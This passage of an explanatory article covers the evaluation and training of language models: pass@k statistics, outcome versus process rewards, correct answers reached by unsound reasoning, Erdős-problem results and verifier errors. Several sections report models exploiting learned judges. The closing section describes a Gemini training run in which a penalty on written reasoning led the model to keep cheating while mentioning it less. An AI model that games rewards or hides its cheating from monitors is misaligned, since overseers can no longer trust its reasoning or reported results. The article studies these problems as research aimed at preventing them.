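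Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts that all failed. If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, there are 252 ways to pick five attempts and 21 ways to pick five failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 92%. Treating 3/10 as the true success rate gives a simpler calculation, 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83%, but its result is too low on average.

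The opposite measure is the chance that all k attempts succeed, which the tester estimates as C(c, k) / C(n, k). A model that succeeds 90% of the time has only a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding eight times in a row. Accuracy on a single attempt can hide large differences in this respect:

| Model | One attempt | At least one of eight | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves 90 of 100 tasks every time and the rest never | 90% | 90% | 90% |
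| Solves each of 100 tasks 90% of the time | 90% | nearly 100% | 43% |

Which column matters depends on whether anyone can recognize a success. A programmer with a good set of tests can run eight attempts and keep one that passes. A customer who asks an automated agent for a refund gets one attempt, and the company needs nearly all such attempts to succeed. Testers also report a model's time horizon, the length of task it can handle, at both 50% and 80% success rates because some uses need this reliability.

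Pass@k has a weakness on tests that check only the final answer, because each extra attempt is another chance to guess. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest that testers often give to language models, has 30 problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that ignores the problem and picks one of these numbers at random is right once in a thousand attempts on average. Over 1,024 attempts, its chance of being right at least once is 1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴, or about 64%, so on average it would get credit for 19 of the 30 problems. A real model can usually narrow down the plausible answers, so its guesses would be right more often.

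### Does reinforcement learning add competence?

Reinforcement learning is training with rewards, and in mathematics and programming developers can use outcome rewards. Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches a model new competence or only makes it more reliable at things the "base" model, the version before this training, could already do occasionally.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models trained by reinforcement learning with their base models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with few attempts per question, but the base models overtook them when both had many attempts. They also found that the base models could already produce the lines of reasoning that the trained models used, and concluded that the base model limits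 what such training can achieve. In their experiments, a model could gain new patterns of reasoning by distillation, or learning from another model's outputs.

Which of two models scores higher can depend on how many attempts they are allowed. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems in 10% of its attempts. After training, it solves 80 of the problems in 80% of its attempts and never solves the other 20. On a single attempt at each problem, the trained model solves 64 problems on average and the base model solves 10. With 64 attempts at each, the base model solves practically all 100, but the trained model solves only 80 because training removed its occasional successes on the other 20.

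The random program that "solves" 19 contest problems suggests another explanation, that some of the base models' late successes were guesses. Wen and colleagues (2025) reply in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* with a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the written reasoning are correct. This excludes, for example, attempts with "miracle steps" that jump to the right answer without support. If only one of the 3 successes in the earlier 10-attempt example was soundly reasoned, the five-attempt figure drops from 92% to 50%. Wen and colleagues conclude that outcome rewards do promote correct reasoning.

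The stricter measure needs a judge to check the reasoning, and the judge's mistakes add up over many attempts. Suppose the random program attached a plausible but unsound derivation to each answer, and the judge wrongly accepted one in ten. The program's score at 1,024 attempts would fall from 64% to about 10%. Guessing is a less convincing explanation for success on the programming tasks, since random code is very unlikely to pass a set of tests.

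*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model* (2026) continued the dispute, arguing that training can add competence provided the model works through a curriculum. The usual reason for a curriculum is that a model can't learn from an outcome reward on a problem it never solves, because no attempt earns the reward. The model can succeed at easier problems first, and what it learns from them may help it solve harder ones.

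Much of the disagreement is about how many attempts a model may have before its success counts as an ability. Harding and Sharadin's imaginary program UNIFORM, which picks every word at random, would write a correct solution to any problem if it ran for long enough, so its pass@k approaches 100% as the number of attempts, k, grows. Saying that a base model "could already" solve a problem therefore means little without a number of attempts. By Harding and Sharadin's standard of reliable success, a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts does not yet have the ability, so training that raises the rate to nine in ten adds that ability. But if a checker can pick out the one correct solution in a thousand, the base model and the checker together are already reliable.

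### When one success is enough

A model has to find a proof only once. If it fails 999 times and then proves an open conjecture, mathematicians have the same theorem as if it had succeeded on the first attempt. Lucky guesses are also not a concern if the proof is written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

The theorem is weak evidence of how the model will do on the next problem, though. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who observed in a 2026 lecture that successes "are announced and failures are not". They add that without the number of failures, announced solutions are "a numerator without a denominator".

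To compare successes with the number of attempts, Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 from a website he runs on the problems of Paul Erdős, a prolific twentieth-century mathematician. Each was important enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Five models had one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and had to prove or disprove it in Lean. A program checked that they had proved the exact statement and had not tampered with its definitions. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68, and the other four models resolved none.

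The rate of 2 in 68, or about 3% (95% interval roughly 0.4% to 10%), estimates GPT-6 Astra's chance of solving another problem of this kind under the same limits. Adamczewski and Bloom use it to calculate that a solution costs about $10,000 when failures are included, although the two successful attempts cost $218 and $247.

They then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets, and it resolved five of the conjectures at least once:

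| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

It also made 172 attempts on 56 of the other conjectures, and all of them failed. Altogether the attempts cost over $220,000.

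The five theorems are equally valid, but the success counts differ as evidence of the model's ability. The model succeeded every time on problems 74 and 126, and on a first look Bloom and Adamczewski think it found three distinct arguments for each, so those results were probably not luck. On problems 548 and 571, a single attempt would probably have failed. Three failures on one problem are likewise weak evidence that the model cannot solve it, since a model with a 50% success rate would fail three times in a row one time in eight. The 172 failures together are stronger evidence. If the model had the same success rate on all 56 problems, that rate would have to be below about 2% for so long a run of failures to be reasonably likely.

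Problem 1 shows the difference between a benchmark score and a mathematical result. It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. Erdős conjectured in 1931 that the largest number in such a set is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra disproved this during the official benchmark run. The disproof cost $405, which exceeded the $300 limit the evaluators had set before they knew the model's price. They rightly left it out of the score, which compares models on equal budgets, but mathematicians still now know that the conjecture is false.

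Other counts cover easier or more varied problems. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reports that a public database of attempts showed a success rate of 1 to 2% when GPT-5.2 Pro was solving its first Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom mention a proof-searching agent that resolved nine of 353 formal statements of Erdős problems, or about 2.5%. In August 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems. Thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI researcher Noam Brown acknowledging that the company had tried others without success.

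The largest count came from OpenAI, which released 722 papers on 372 open problems on October 6, 2026. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so it had results on about 9% of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 as full solutions (about 6% of the problems posed) and another 27% as solutions of special cases. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen.

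These are counts of problems, and a problem may have taken several attempts. The distinction affects the computing time per result. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the computing behind an average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive service at the time. If the model spent as long on each problem it failed to solve, the average would be about 32 hours per result, more than ten times as much.

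Success rates also depend heavily on who picks the problems. Leech and colleagues contrast the 9% with a rate of 45% for an earlier OpenAI announcement, but the lower rate doesn't imply that the model had become worse. A fixed list makes comparison easier. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records which of Bloom's 68 problems anyone has solved, with or without AI, and 17 had been solved by October 29. At least five of those were problems that GPT-6 Astra had tried several times without success.

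## Mathematics: right answers from wrong reasoning

A computer checked every step of the Erdős proofs. But most of the mathematics problems that developers use to train and test language models come only with a known answer, often a single number. The verifier checks the answer but not the reasoning, so a faulty solution can earn full credit.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a set of school problems. Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use every two days? A model worked out that he uses six a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and got the correct answer, 12.

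The answer is right, so a user who only wanted the number would have no complaint. But a student who wanted to learn the method would be worse off, and so might a developer who took the answer as a sign that the model could solve similar problems.

### Early results favored checking the steps

Uesato and colleagues trained a language model in two main ways. One version imitated step-by-step solutions written by people, which is a form of process feedback. The other learned from its own attempts that reached the right final answer. Their results were almost equally good, with wrong final answers on 22.3% of problems for the first version and 23.5% for the second. Human graders read a sample of the solutions with right answers and found at least one wrong step in 11.4% of the first version's and 19.8% of the second's. Both figures are rough because the graders often disagreed. If an error counts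 only when both graders marked it, the figures fall to 4.8% and 7.9%.

Uesato and colleagues also trained a reward model, a separate model that learns to score solutions, using labels that recorded only whether each final answer was right. Its scores nevertheless agreed with human judgments of the individual steps 85% of the time, and with its own training labels only 77%. They suspect that recognizing a bad step was easier for the model than working out the answer. When they used its scores as the training reward instead of the answer check, the share of right answers with a wrong step fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. They caution that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to the right answer.

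Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI then tried process feedback on a larger scale. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, they had people label 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to competition problems. They trained one reward model on these labels and another on whether the final answer was right. A fixed model wrote many solutions to each test problem, and each reward model picked the solution it scored highest. The step-trained reward model picked a solution with the right answer on 78.2% of the problems. On 234 newer exam questions in science and mathematics, it did so 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for the answer-trained one and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

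Part of the advantage came from solutions that reached the right answer through faulty working. The automatic answer check labeled them correct, so the reward model trained on answers learned to score faulty working highly. Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which a large reward model supplied the labels and could mark such solutions down. Training on one label per solution then worked better than before, but training on a label for each step still worked best.

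OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) presented process supervision as having a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method was also the more accurate one. The announcement describes a model that OpenAI trained by rewarding each correct step. In the experiments, though, the reward models only chose among finished solutions, and OpenAI did not use their scores to train the model that wrote the solutions. Choosing is easier for a reward model than guiding training, because it only has to rank solutions from a fixed model. In training, the model changes in response to the reward and will drift toward any mistake that the reward model scores highly.

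### Why developers chose outcome rewards anyway

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that had learned to reason from outcome rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that the reward depended on whether the final answer was right and whether the response used the required format, so nobody had to label individual reasoning steps. During training, the model's accuracy on a single attempt at the American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The DeepSeek team suspected that human ideas of good reasoning might keep the model from finding better methods.

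DeepSeek's team had avoided reward models for reasoning tasks, whether they scored answers or steps, because the language model learned to exploit them in large training runs and retraining them took a lot of computing. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how several research projects developed, lists two more of DeepSeek's reasons for dropping process rewards: it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning, and hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct.

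Other groups had similar trouble rewarding individual reasoning steps. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024), models trained against a step-scoring reward model began to produce nonsensical text or unnecessary steps. Limiting how much reward a solution could collect reduced the problem. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) divided reasoning into steps by sentence, line break and explicit marker, and scored the steps with a language model, fixed rules and a measure of the model's uncertainty. None of these methods helped at any of the three model sizes tested. Plausible step rewards, where they existed, each suited only one kind of task, so a reward for linear algebra was no use for logic.

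By September 2026, *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) described reinforcement learning with automatic answer checks as the dominant method for mathematical reasoning. The case for this method was mostly practical, so it remains unclear how harmful it is when a model reaches the right answer through wrong reasoning.

### How training credits a lucky answer

DeepSeek's training method, group relative policy optimization, has the model attempt each problem several times and scores every attempt against the others:

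normalized reward = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model makes eight attempts and one reaches the right answer. That attempt gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, so the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.33. The attempt with the right answer then gets a normalized score of (1 − 0.125)/0.33, or about +2.65, and each of the others gets about −0.38. Training makes the whole text of the attempt with the right answer more likely, including any wrong steps, and the text of the others less likely, including any good steps. The scores are the same whether the right answer came from a sound derivation or a guess.

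| Right answers out of eight | Normalized reward if right | Normalized reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

A right answer gets the most credit on problems the model rarely gets right, which are also where it is most likely to be lucky. Suppose 5% of a model's attempts reach the right answer through unsound reasoning. If another 60% solve the problem soundly, lucky answers make up 5/65 of those that get credit, or about 8%. If only 2% solve it soundly, lucky answers make up 5/7, or about 71%. Developers often want to train on hard problems because the model has the most to learn from them, so they can't dismiss the second case as unusual.

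Wen and colleagues, who argued that outcome rewards promote correct reasoning, have a theorem that seems to answer this worry. Let α be the chance that a soundly reasoned attempt ends in the right answer, and β the chance that an unsound one does. If α is greater than β and the group is large, the average normalized reward is positive for sound attempts and negative for unsound ones. For sound attempts it is

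(1 − p)(α − β)/σ

where p is the share of attempts that are sound and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. For unsound attempts it is −p(α − β)/σ.

The theorem holds even when most credited answers are lucky. In the hard case above, if all the sound attempts end in the right answer, 7% of attempts succeed and σ is about 0.26. Each right answer gets about +3.65 and each wrong one about −0.27. The sound attempts average +3.65, and the unsound ones average −0.07 because the total penalty for their many failures is slightly larger than the total credit for their few lucky successes.

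But that average covers every kind of unsound reasoning. Suppose unsound attempts reach the right answer only through one shortcut, such as checking a few small cases and assuming the pattern continues. The model uses it in a tenth of its attempts, and it works half the time. The shortcut then averages about +1.69, so training strengthens it, while the other unsound attempts get −0.27. The theorem also gives no guarantee when p is zero. With no sound attempts, training can only choose among unsound methods, and it favors the ones that most often reach the right answer.

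Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, found problems on which p does appear to have been close to zero. They gave 146 competition problems to DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained with outcome rewards, and had mathematics graduate students check the solutions. The final answer was right for 117 problems, or 80.1%, but the reasoning was sound for only 58, or 39.7%. On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, 13 of 31 answers were right, but none of the 13 had a sound derivation. The graders required every step to follow from the earlier ones, so a solution with a gap in its argument failed just as a pure guess did. Guo and colleagues didn't grade any models from before the training, so their figures can't show whether outcome rewards made the reasoning worse or merely failed to improve it.

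### Miracle steps

The most detailed study of how models reach right answers by wrong reasoning is *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025). The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with outcome rewards and collected four solutions to each of 170 competition-style problems, 680 in all. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of the ways in which a faulty solution can still arrive at the right answer. Four people with training in advanced mathematics then checked each solution and revised the list, ending up with six kinds of false positive:

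| Kind | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Dividing by x without checking that x isn't zero, when it happens not to be | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Canceling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralization | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3 and declaring the rule true for all n | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Some confused working, then suddenly the right value with no derivation | 21 |
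| Unverified assumptions | Assuming a triangle is equilateral, when the largest one happens to be | 18 |
| Irrelevant errors | Finding x = −5 instead of 5, when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

These errors differ in how much they reveal about competence. Someone who forgets to rule out x = 0 may still understand the problem well, but someone who cancels the sixes in 16/64 is using a method that works for only a few fractions. In one solution with a miracle step, the model had to find two functions. After two failed attempts, it wrote down the correct pair, f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, without deriving it. It then checked only n = 1 and declared that the pair worked for every n.

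One explanation for such leaps is that the model memorized the answer during training. To test this, the researchers made the model answer without any working and collected its 64 most likely answers. Across the four sets of problems, the right answer was among the 64 for between 33% and 73% of the samples. The figure was 83% for samples that had produced miracle steps and 63% for the other kinds of false positive. That fits the explanation, but a 20-point gap with so few miracle steps is modest evidence. The right answer can also appear among the 64 because it is a small whole number or because the model has narrowed the possibilities. The researchers call the link a correlation because they couldn't inspect all of the model's training data.

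They next tested four leading models of 2025 on 32 problems. The percentages below are shares of the right answers.

| Model | Right answers out of 32 | Unsound reasoning among them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 29 | 4 (14%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 8 (30%) |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (thinking) | 26 | 11 (42%) |
| o4-mini | 25 | 12 (48%) |

The researchers had picked problems that their small model sometimes answered correctly in 32 attempts but never with sound reasoning. Lucky right answers were therefore unusually likely, so the error rates in the table don't represent ordinary mathematics. The table does show that stronger models could also reach right answers through unsound reasoning on these problems.

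One of the problems asks how many pairs of positive numbers a and b satisfy (1 + 2a)(2 + 2b)(2a + b) = 32ab. A short proof uses the fact that the sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product. The three factors are therefore at least 2√(2a), 4√b and 2√(2ab), and these bounds multiply to 32ab. Equality requires 2a = 1, b = 1 and 2a = b, so the only pair is a = 1/2 and b = 1. Claude 4 Sonnet found this pair by trial, tried some others without success, and concluded that there were no more. Its count was correct but unproven, and the same method would have failed on a problem with a second, less obvious pair.

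### Rewarding the whole solution

The researchers' remedy was to reward the quality of the reasoning. For each training problem, Gemini wrote a rubric listing what any sound solution must do, such as checking a condition before relying on it or justifying a general claim. The rubric had to allow for any valid method. The researchers trained a second small model to score each solution against its rubric from 0 to 10, and used that score as the reward.

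They trained Qwen3-4B-Base once with outcome rewards and once with rubric rewards, keeping everything else the same. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, verified pass@1024 rose from 26.7% with outcome rewards to 62.6% with rubric rewards. Like Wen and colleagues' measure, it counts only soundly reasoned successes. Ordinary pass@1024 also rose, from about 58% to 84%. Across the evaluation, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50 and neglected preconditions from 232 to 113. Irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to longer solutions with more checking, and so more opportunities for mistakes.

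People could not grade so many solutions, so Gemini judged these larger runs. The researchers compared its verdicts with those of human experts on about 860 right answers and found 88% agreement. Gemini was stricter than the experts, rejecting 17% of the solutions they considered sound and accepting 3% of those they considered unsound. Even a 3% rate can produce many wrong acceptances over 1,024 attempts. However, Gemini wrongly accepted 8 of 152 unsound solutions by the outcome-trained model and only 1 of 153 by the rubric-trained one. Such mistakes would have favored the outcome-trained model, so they probably don't explain the rubric-trained model's improvement.

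The same human verdicts suggest that the reasoning behind right answers improved less than the headline figures imply. Experts found unsound reasoning in about 38% of the outcome-trained model's right answers and 33% of the rubric-trained model's. Much of the rubric's benefit may therefore have come from adding sound solutions to hard problems rather than eliminating unsound ones. Unlike an outcome reward, a rubric can give partial credit when every attempt fails.

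Rubric scores can also credit lucky answers, since 17.6% of solutions with the right answer and a perfect score of 10 were false positives. The scoring model stayed fixed throughout training, so a longer run would have given the language model more chances to learn which errors the scoring model misses. The method relied on Gemini to write the rubrics, and the researchers had to discard problems that Gemini got wrong, so it is hard to use for training a model stronger than the one that writes the rubrics.

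### Does the answer depend on the written reasoning?

A sound written derivation doesn't prove that the model used it to reach its answer. A student can copy an answer from the back of the book and then write out correct working. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, a Stanford study from April 2026, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues measured two ways in which written reasoning can fail to explain an answer.

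Their first measure, causal importance, tests whether the answer depends on the reasoning. They cut the reasoning off after its first k tokens (words or pieces of words), make the model answer at once, and record the probability p_k that it gives its original answer. They then compare p_k with p_T, the probability after all T tokens:

causal importance = (1/T) × Σ JS(p_k, p_T), summed over k from 1 to T

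JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probabilities are equal and increases as they differ more. Causal importance is zero if the model would give the same answer with the same probability wherever the reasoning stopped, which means the answer was effectively settled before the reasoning began.

The second measure, sufficiency, tests whether a reader could get the answer from the reasoning. Yu and colleagues delete the answer from the text and give the rest to another model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the original question and once without it. The reasoning scores 1 if GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. A low score means the text was too vague to be useful, but a high score proves little because reasoning can pass this test while missing some steps.

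They trained Qwen2.5-3B with outcome rewards on 40 kinds of puzzle, including geometry, logic and the manipulation of tables of numbers. Accuracy improved, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 and sufficiency fell on 17. By the end of training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 kinds. When the task was to rotate, mirror and crop a grid of numbers, the model often learned to write a general plan and then give the right answer without writing out the intermediate grids.

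As a check, the researchers trained the model again on the same puzzles, this time having it answer directly. On puzzles where both measures had ended up below 0.15, the version that wrote out its reasoning finished about 5 percentage points less accurate than the direct version, while on the rest it finished 18 points more accurate. So low scores did identify cases where the reasoning contributed little. They don't imply that the model was incompetent at those puzzles, since it could solve many of them without writing anything down, but its written reasoning would have told a reader nothing useful about how it solved them.

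The exception was puzzles on which accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points, where both measures reliably improved. Plausibly, gains that large require a method the model cannot carry out without writing, while smaller gains can come from shortcuts.

One of two remedies that worked was to have the model imitate a few good examples before training it with outcome rewards. Yu and colleagues took eight kinds of puzzle on which causal importance and sufficiency had both been near zero, and had a stronger model, o3-mini, write out reasoning as if teaching a student. Without these examples, causal importance ended near 0.05 and accuracy near 30%. When the model imitated 64 of them first, training with outcome rewards raised causal importance to about 0.4 and sufficiency from below 0.1 to about 0.65. With enough examples, accuracy also rose, to between 50% and 63%.

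The other remedy was to add one of the two measures to the reward:

total reward = outcome reward + sufficiency

or the same with causal importance. Rewarding either one generally raised both, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could cheat on sufficiency by repeating the question in its reasoning, so Yu and colleagues scored the results again with any paraphrase of the question removed, and the gains remained. Not every reward that depends on written reasoning is so benign, since penalties on it have taught models to leave things out. The models in this study were also small, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may have more they can do without writing it down.

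### Steps that a program can check

Developers' trouble with process rewards came mainly from using one language model to judge another's steps. In chess and arithmetic, a program can judge the steps instead. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, first trained models to analyze chess positions in a fixed format, with a separate statement for each fact: which piece a move captures, how likely it is to win, how play might continue. A program could then extract each statement and check it against the rules of chess or the analysis of Stockfish, a strong chess program. The reward combined the quality of the chosen move with the accuracy of these statements, and gave more weight to the kinds of statement the model still got wrong.

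| Model and training | Chose the best move | Average error in stated chance of winning | Chose the move its own analysis rated highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, imitation only | 21.2% | 31 points | 96.1% |
| Then outcome reward | 53.4% | 45 points | 72.1% |
| Then outcome and step rewards | 53.6% | 22 points | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, imitation only | 21.5% | 35 points | 97.8% |
| Then outcome reward | 54.1% | 73 points | 31.2% |
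| Then outcome and step rewards | 54.5% | 29 points | 98.5% |

The outcome reward more than doubled the rate of best moves but made the explanations worse. Afterward, the second model contradicted its own analysis in more than two-thirds of positions. The step rewards repaired the explanations and made almost no difference to the moves. They would be worth using for someone who wanted to learn from the analysis or find out why a move was bad, but not for someone who only wanted to win at chess.

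A much smaller model gave a similar result on school mathematics. Outcome rewards raised its accuracy from 45% to 76%, but the share of solutions whose final answer matched the conclusion of their reasoning fell from 82% to 62%. Step rewards also raised accuracy to 76%, and they raised that share to 89%. Kim and colleagues write in their abstract that outcome rewards also degraded the arithmetic within steps, but in their results it improved slightly, from 64% correct to 66%. With step rewards, 91% of the arithmetic was correct.

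The model could still choose a move first and then write accurate, consistent statements to support it, and this reward would not reveal that. Detecting it would take a test like Yu and colleagues' causal importance, which cuts the reasoning short and checks whether the answer changes.

Other projects in 2026 applied the same idea to logic and to programs. *VeriLogic* (2026) has a model state whether a conclusion follows and submit a formal proof that a program can check. If the model correctly judges that the conclusion follows but the proof fails, it earns credit only for the judgment. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) derives its checks from the declared types of a program's inputs and outputs, so nobody has to label steps. *VeriGate* (2026) advises against relying mainly on learned judges of reasoning, because a model that trains against one can exploit its quirks. However,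 program checks cover only some reasoning. *VeriLogic* checks proofs and verdicts but can't verify every sentence of the reasoning around them, and no program can evaluate most mathematical writing the way Stockfish evaluates chess positions.

### When the verifier is wrong

Even checks of the final answer are sometimes wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, October 2026), a review of 58 studies, found that programs that compare answers by fixed rules err mostly by rejecting correct answers, for instance because a model wrote 0.5 where the key has 1/2, while language models that judge answers err mostly by accepting wrong ones. In one study of 500 competition problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

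*Where the Verifier Fails* describes a way to find such errors without asking a person or another model. The known answer is rewritten in a way that cannot change its meaning, so a verifier that rejects the new version has certainly made a mistake. Wrong acceptances are found by changing the answer's meaning and checking whether the verifier still accepts it. Gupta and Joshi report an audit in which four versions of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of equivalent rewrites, so a model's measured score can depend a good deal on which checker the tester installed.

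If the errors are random, their effect on training depends on a single number:

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

A perfect verifier has J = 1, and one that ignores the answer has J = 0. The rule-based checker in that study has a J of about 0.90, and the language model about 0.50. As long as J stays above zero, lowering it mostly slows learning. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and a model still improved from 5% to 72% on a standard test, compared with 76% when the rewards were correct. But another model collapsed when they reversed only 30%, so a J above zero does not guarantee that a model will learn.

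Whether an answer counts as a false positive depends on what the verifier is meant to detect. A program that compares numbers perfectly has a J of 1 for detecting right answers, but its J for detecting sound reasoning on Guo and colleagues' problems would be about 0.33, because 59 of the 88 unsound solutions and all the sound ones had right answers. The second J is the same quantity as α − β in Wen and colleagues' theorem, the difference in success rate between sound and unsound attempts. It measures how well right answers indicate sound reasoning on a given set of problems.

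Errors that a model can learn to trigger do much more harm than random errors. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a verifier wrongly rewarded responses containing the word "python", and the model's accuracy on arithmetic tasks ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. When the same sort of reward appeared only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. In another study, a language model served as the judge and tended to reward phrases that usually introduce reasoning. After training, 94% of the model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

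Nearly all of this evidence comes from Alibaba's Qwen models. They were used in 44 of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, in the work on miracle steps, and in most of the experiments by Yu and colleagues and Kim and colleagues. Random rewards raised one Qwen model's score on a standard test by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Models from other families gained little or got worse with random rewards. One possible reason is that the test was in the Qwen model's training data. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. If so, some of the gains that researchers have credited to a better reward may come from recalling memorized answers.

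Models can learn to exploit reward models that score steps, as they can other learned judges. In one study, a model trained against such a judge lost 43% of the reward it had gained when researchers rephrased its solutions without changing their content, because it had partly learned to write in a style that the judge scored highly. In another study, a small model's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 71% to 31% after it was trained against a step-scoring reward model.

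## Process rewards that went wrong: the penalty on Gemini's written reasoning

The step rewards in mathematics were deliberate, but in October 2026 Google described a training run in which it had accidentally made reward depend on part of the process. The company had meant to penalize a model for cheating, which here means earning reward through a shortcut the task's designers did not intend, and the penalty was applied to the model's written reasoning. By the end of the run, the model wrote much less about cheating, but its solutions showed more signs of it.

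Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the case to explain why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. The figures come from a passage of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small, and it did not lead to a production model.

### What the figures measure

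| What Google measured | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| Wording about cheating in the reasoning | down 61% |
| Features of the solutions that tend to go with cheating | up 26% |
| Share of cheats that the reasoning did not mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The first figure comes from the reasoning alone. A developer who looked only at the reasoning would have thought the penalty seemed to work, because a model that had stopped cheating would also write less about cheating. The developer would have had to check the solutions to see that this model had not stopped.

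The 61% is not a count of admitted cheats, either. If the model cheated 100 times at the start, and cheating rose by the same 26% as the features that go with it, then silent cheats rose from about 11 of the first 100 to about 46 of the later 126. Openly mentioned cheats fell only from about 89 to 80, so the model may have used fewer words about many of the cheats it still mentioned. These counts are rough because a suspicious feature is not proof of a cheat.

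Someone reading the reasoning to catch cheats would have missed about one in nine at the start and more than one in three at the end. That is a serious loss, although most cheats were still visible.

In a comparable run, Google hid the reasoning from the part of training that issued the penalty, and wording about cheating stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in such wording. The penalty may not have caused the rise in cheating, because a reward for results strengthens any cheat that works, whether or not the reasoning is penalized.

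### Why the wording changed and the cheating did not

A process reward can depend only on the parts of the process that the verifier sees. Suppose a solution that passes earns 1 point, and the verifier deducts 0.5 if the reasoning mentions a shortcut. Honest attempts pass 40% of the time, and the shortcut always passes. The average reward is then 0.4 for honest work, 0.5 for a shortcut that the reasoning mentions, and 1 for a shortcut that it doesn't. Doubling the penalty lowers the reward for a mentioned shortcut to 0 but leaves the reward for an unmentioned one at 1, so training still favors taking the shortcut without mentioning it. Honest work earns more on average only if another check catches more than 60% of unmentioned shortcuts and cancels their reward.

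Leaving out a sentence is also a much smaller change than learning to solve the problem. Training strengthens behavior a model already shows some of the time, and this model left 11.2% of its cheats out of its written reasoning from the start. Some models may need very little training to make such omissions. Cheng notes that Gemini models generally score higher than OpenAI's on CoTControl, a benchmark of how well a model can control its written reasoning.

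Researchers had seen this pattern before, and Anthropic has made the same mistake as Google. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that such errors can make deliberate misconduct look unintentional. If a developer then uses the model's reasoning to begin training a later model, that model may partly inherit the habit of concealment.

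The model's reasoning was good evidence of cheating until the reward depended on it. A developer can keep that evidence by reading the reasoning to find and fix flaws in the tasks, without basing any reward on what the model writes.

### Defining, labeling and scoring a step

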